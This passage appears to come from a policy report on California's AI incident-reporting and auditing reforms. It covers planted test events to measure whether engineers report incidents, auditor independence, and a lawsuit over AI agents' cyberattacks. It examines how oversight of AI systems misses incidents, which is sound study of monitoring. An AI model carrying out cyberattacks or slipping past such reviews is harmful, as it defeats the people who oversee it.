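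| Someone marked it as possibly reportable | 6 | 43% |
| It reached the reviewer | 5 | 83% |

Only five of the 20 events reached the reviewer, and more were lost at the interpretation stage than at any other. A better question on the ticket form would therefore help more than additional alerts. The time to reach the reviewer also matters. If a 72-hour deadline starts when someone first sees an event, an event that takes five days to reach the reviewer has already missed it. With only 20 events, the estimate is rough, and the true share that reaches the reviewer could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 49%.

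Other fields have used planted events for years. At many airports, software adds pictures of weapons to the X-ray images of real bags and immediately tells the screener whether she spotted them. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover testers from the Department of Homeland Security had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The testers knew the system's weak points, so an ordinary smuggler would presumably have been caught more often, but the agency probably could not have learned how often screeners missed these items from the screeners' own reports.

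Companies also send their staff fake phishing emails, which imitate criminals' attempts to steal passwords. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2022), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed more than 14,000 employees of one large company for 15 months. Throughout the study, staff reported suspicious emails quickly enough for the company to detect new campaigns early. But the training that employees received after falling for a fake email did not make them more resistant, and may have made them more vulnerable. There is therefore better evidence for planting events to measure reporting than for planting them to teach staff. The detection result may also not carry over to AI logs, because a phishing campaign reaches many people and only one of them has to report it, whereas perhaps only one engineer ever opened the log of run 212.

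No frontier developer appears to have published the results of such a test on its engineers. Staff who know that some alerts are fake may dismiss a real one, so every alert must get the same response until the reviewer has checked it against a sealed list of fakes. The reviewer must do this before anyone notifies the state. Punishing people who miss planted events would encourage staff to flag events just to protect themselves. Like a list of triggers, the test would cover only the kinds of events its designers had thought of.

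### Reforms since the summer of 2026

California has moved first on outside checks. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on auditing on 9 September. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent organisations that verify AI systems. AB 1405 requires a state registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from conducting a "covered AI audit" after that. Later in September, Newsom ordered agencies to speed up the implementation of both laws.

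Both laws define a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. Neither law is mainly about finding missed incidents, and an auditor could confirm that a developer has a written incident procedure and a trained response team without reading any logs. Under the same definition, though, an auditor could reasonably ask for the results of planted events, because they show whether the control works.

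The state's report *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* followed on 18 November. It came from the Government Operations Agency, which consulted four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services. Its recommendations on incidents and auditing, as Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) lists them, include:

- wider reporting of safety incidents to government agencies
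- a deadline of 48 hours for critical safety incidents, in place of 15 days
- whistleblower protection for contractors and former employees
- licences for auditors, which the state could revoke if they lack independence or expertise
- possibly having state officials assign evaluations to auditors, so that companies no longer choose their own

The shorter deadline does little for events that a company hasn't recognised. In the run 212 example, a company that understood on 27 April what had happened would have to report by 29 April instead of 12 May. Nothing would change in the eight weeks before it understood. The wider reporting duty could matter much more if the new categories describe things an engineer can observe.

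The report also calls for independent testing and verification at every stage of a model's training, development and deployment. Testing shows what a model can do under the tester's conditions, but testers would not necessarily see the company's old logs. If lawmakers want auditors to find missed events, the law should explicitly let them read those logs too.

Ziosi, Singer and colleagues also conclude that California needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and to decide how to triage it. If California widened the reporting duty without adding reviewers, the backlog would move from the companies to the state.

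None of the November proposals is law. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on what he calls "full incident reporting". AVERI, a non-profit that works on outside auditing of frontier AI, wants a special legislative session or the use of existing powers, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

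In August, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked for it to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). It mainly proposed requiring developers to monitor their most capable models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, and it also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development. Mandatory monitoring helps developers notice incidents, so it would have helped Anthropic more than OpenAI, whose staff had already seen an alert. OpenAI has already built such monitoring, so complying with the rule would take it less work than it would take a rival that hasn't.

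In one case, a lawsuit may reveal more than any of these checks. In the week of the November report, California's Attorney General sued OpenAI to hold it legally responsible for its agents' cyberattacks. Parties to a lawsuit can usually demand each other's internal documents, and these might establish what OpenAI's staff knew in May and June. But lawsuits are slow and start only after somebody has discovered an event.

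### Cost, confidentiality and independence

Companies can object that outside review is expensive. Reading 2,000 closed tickets at half an hour each takes 1,000 hours, or roughly half a working year for one person, plus the time engineers spend answering questions. A developer with revenue above $500 million can afford that, but it would be a burden for a small developer covered by the same reporting duty, whose sample could reasonably be smaller. One of the November proposals would raise the cost slightly, because it would fund a public computing service through a surcharge on the fees AI companies pay auditors.

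The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the September laws because California would have its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. Duplicate audits would be wasteful, but much of the work in a log review is establishing what happened, and those facts are the same for California and EU regulators. One review could serve several regimes if the reviewer then checks each event against every rule separately.

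Confidentiality is a harder objection. Evaluation logs can contain trade secrets, customers' data and working methods of attack. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, as the law firm Sidley notes, but a log reviewer needs far more than a report contains. Reviewers could work on the company's premises and take away only counts and short descriptions. The outside researchers' visit to OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach suggests this is practical, but they accepted limits that OpenAI asked for, and a mandatory review would need terms that the company can't set.

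The objection about independence comes partly from the auditors themselves. AI evaluators typically work on behalf of the companies whose systems they audit (Johnson, 2026, *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*). Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the developers so that they are invited back. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September asking for standards for independent evaluators. The pool of experts is also small. Of the people who worked on *Trust but Verify*, one has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI and a third the California office that receives incident reports.

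There is good experimental evidence that how auditors are chosen and paid affects what they report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment run with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India, where factories had chosen and paid their own pollution auditors. Those auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had someone else repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

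The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show that assignment alone would be enough. A measurement at a chimney is also easier to repeat than a judgement about a log. An outside auditor who has seen a hundred full disks may close the ticket on run 212 as readily as the engineer did. The nearest equivalent to repeating the measurement would be for the state to plant events in the records an auditor reads, which would show how often auditors miss such events.
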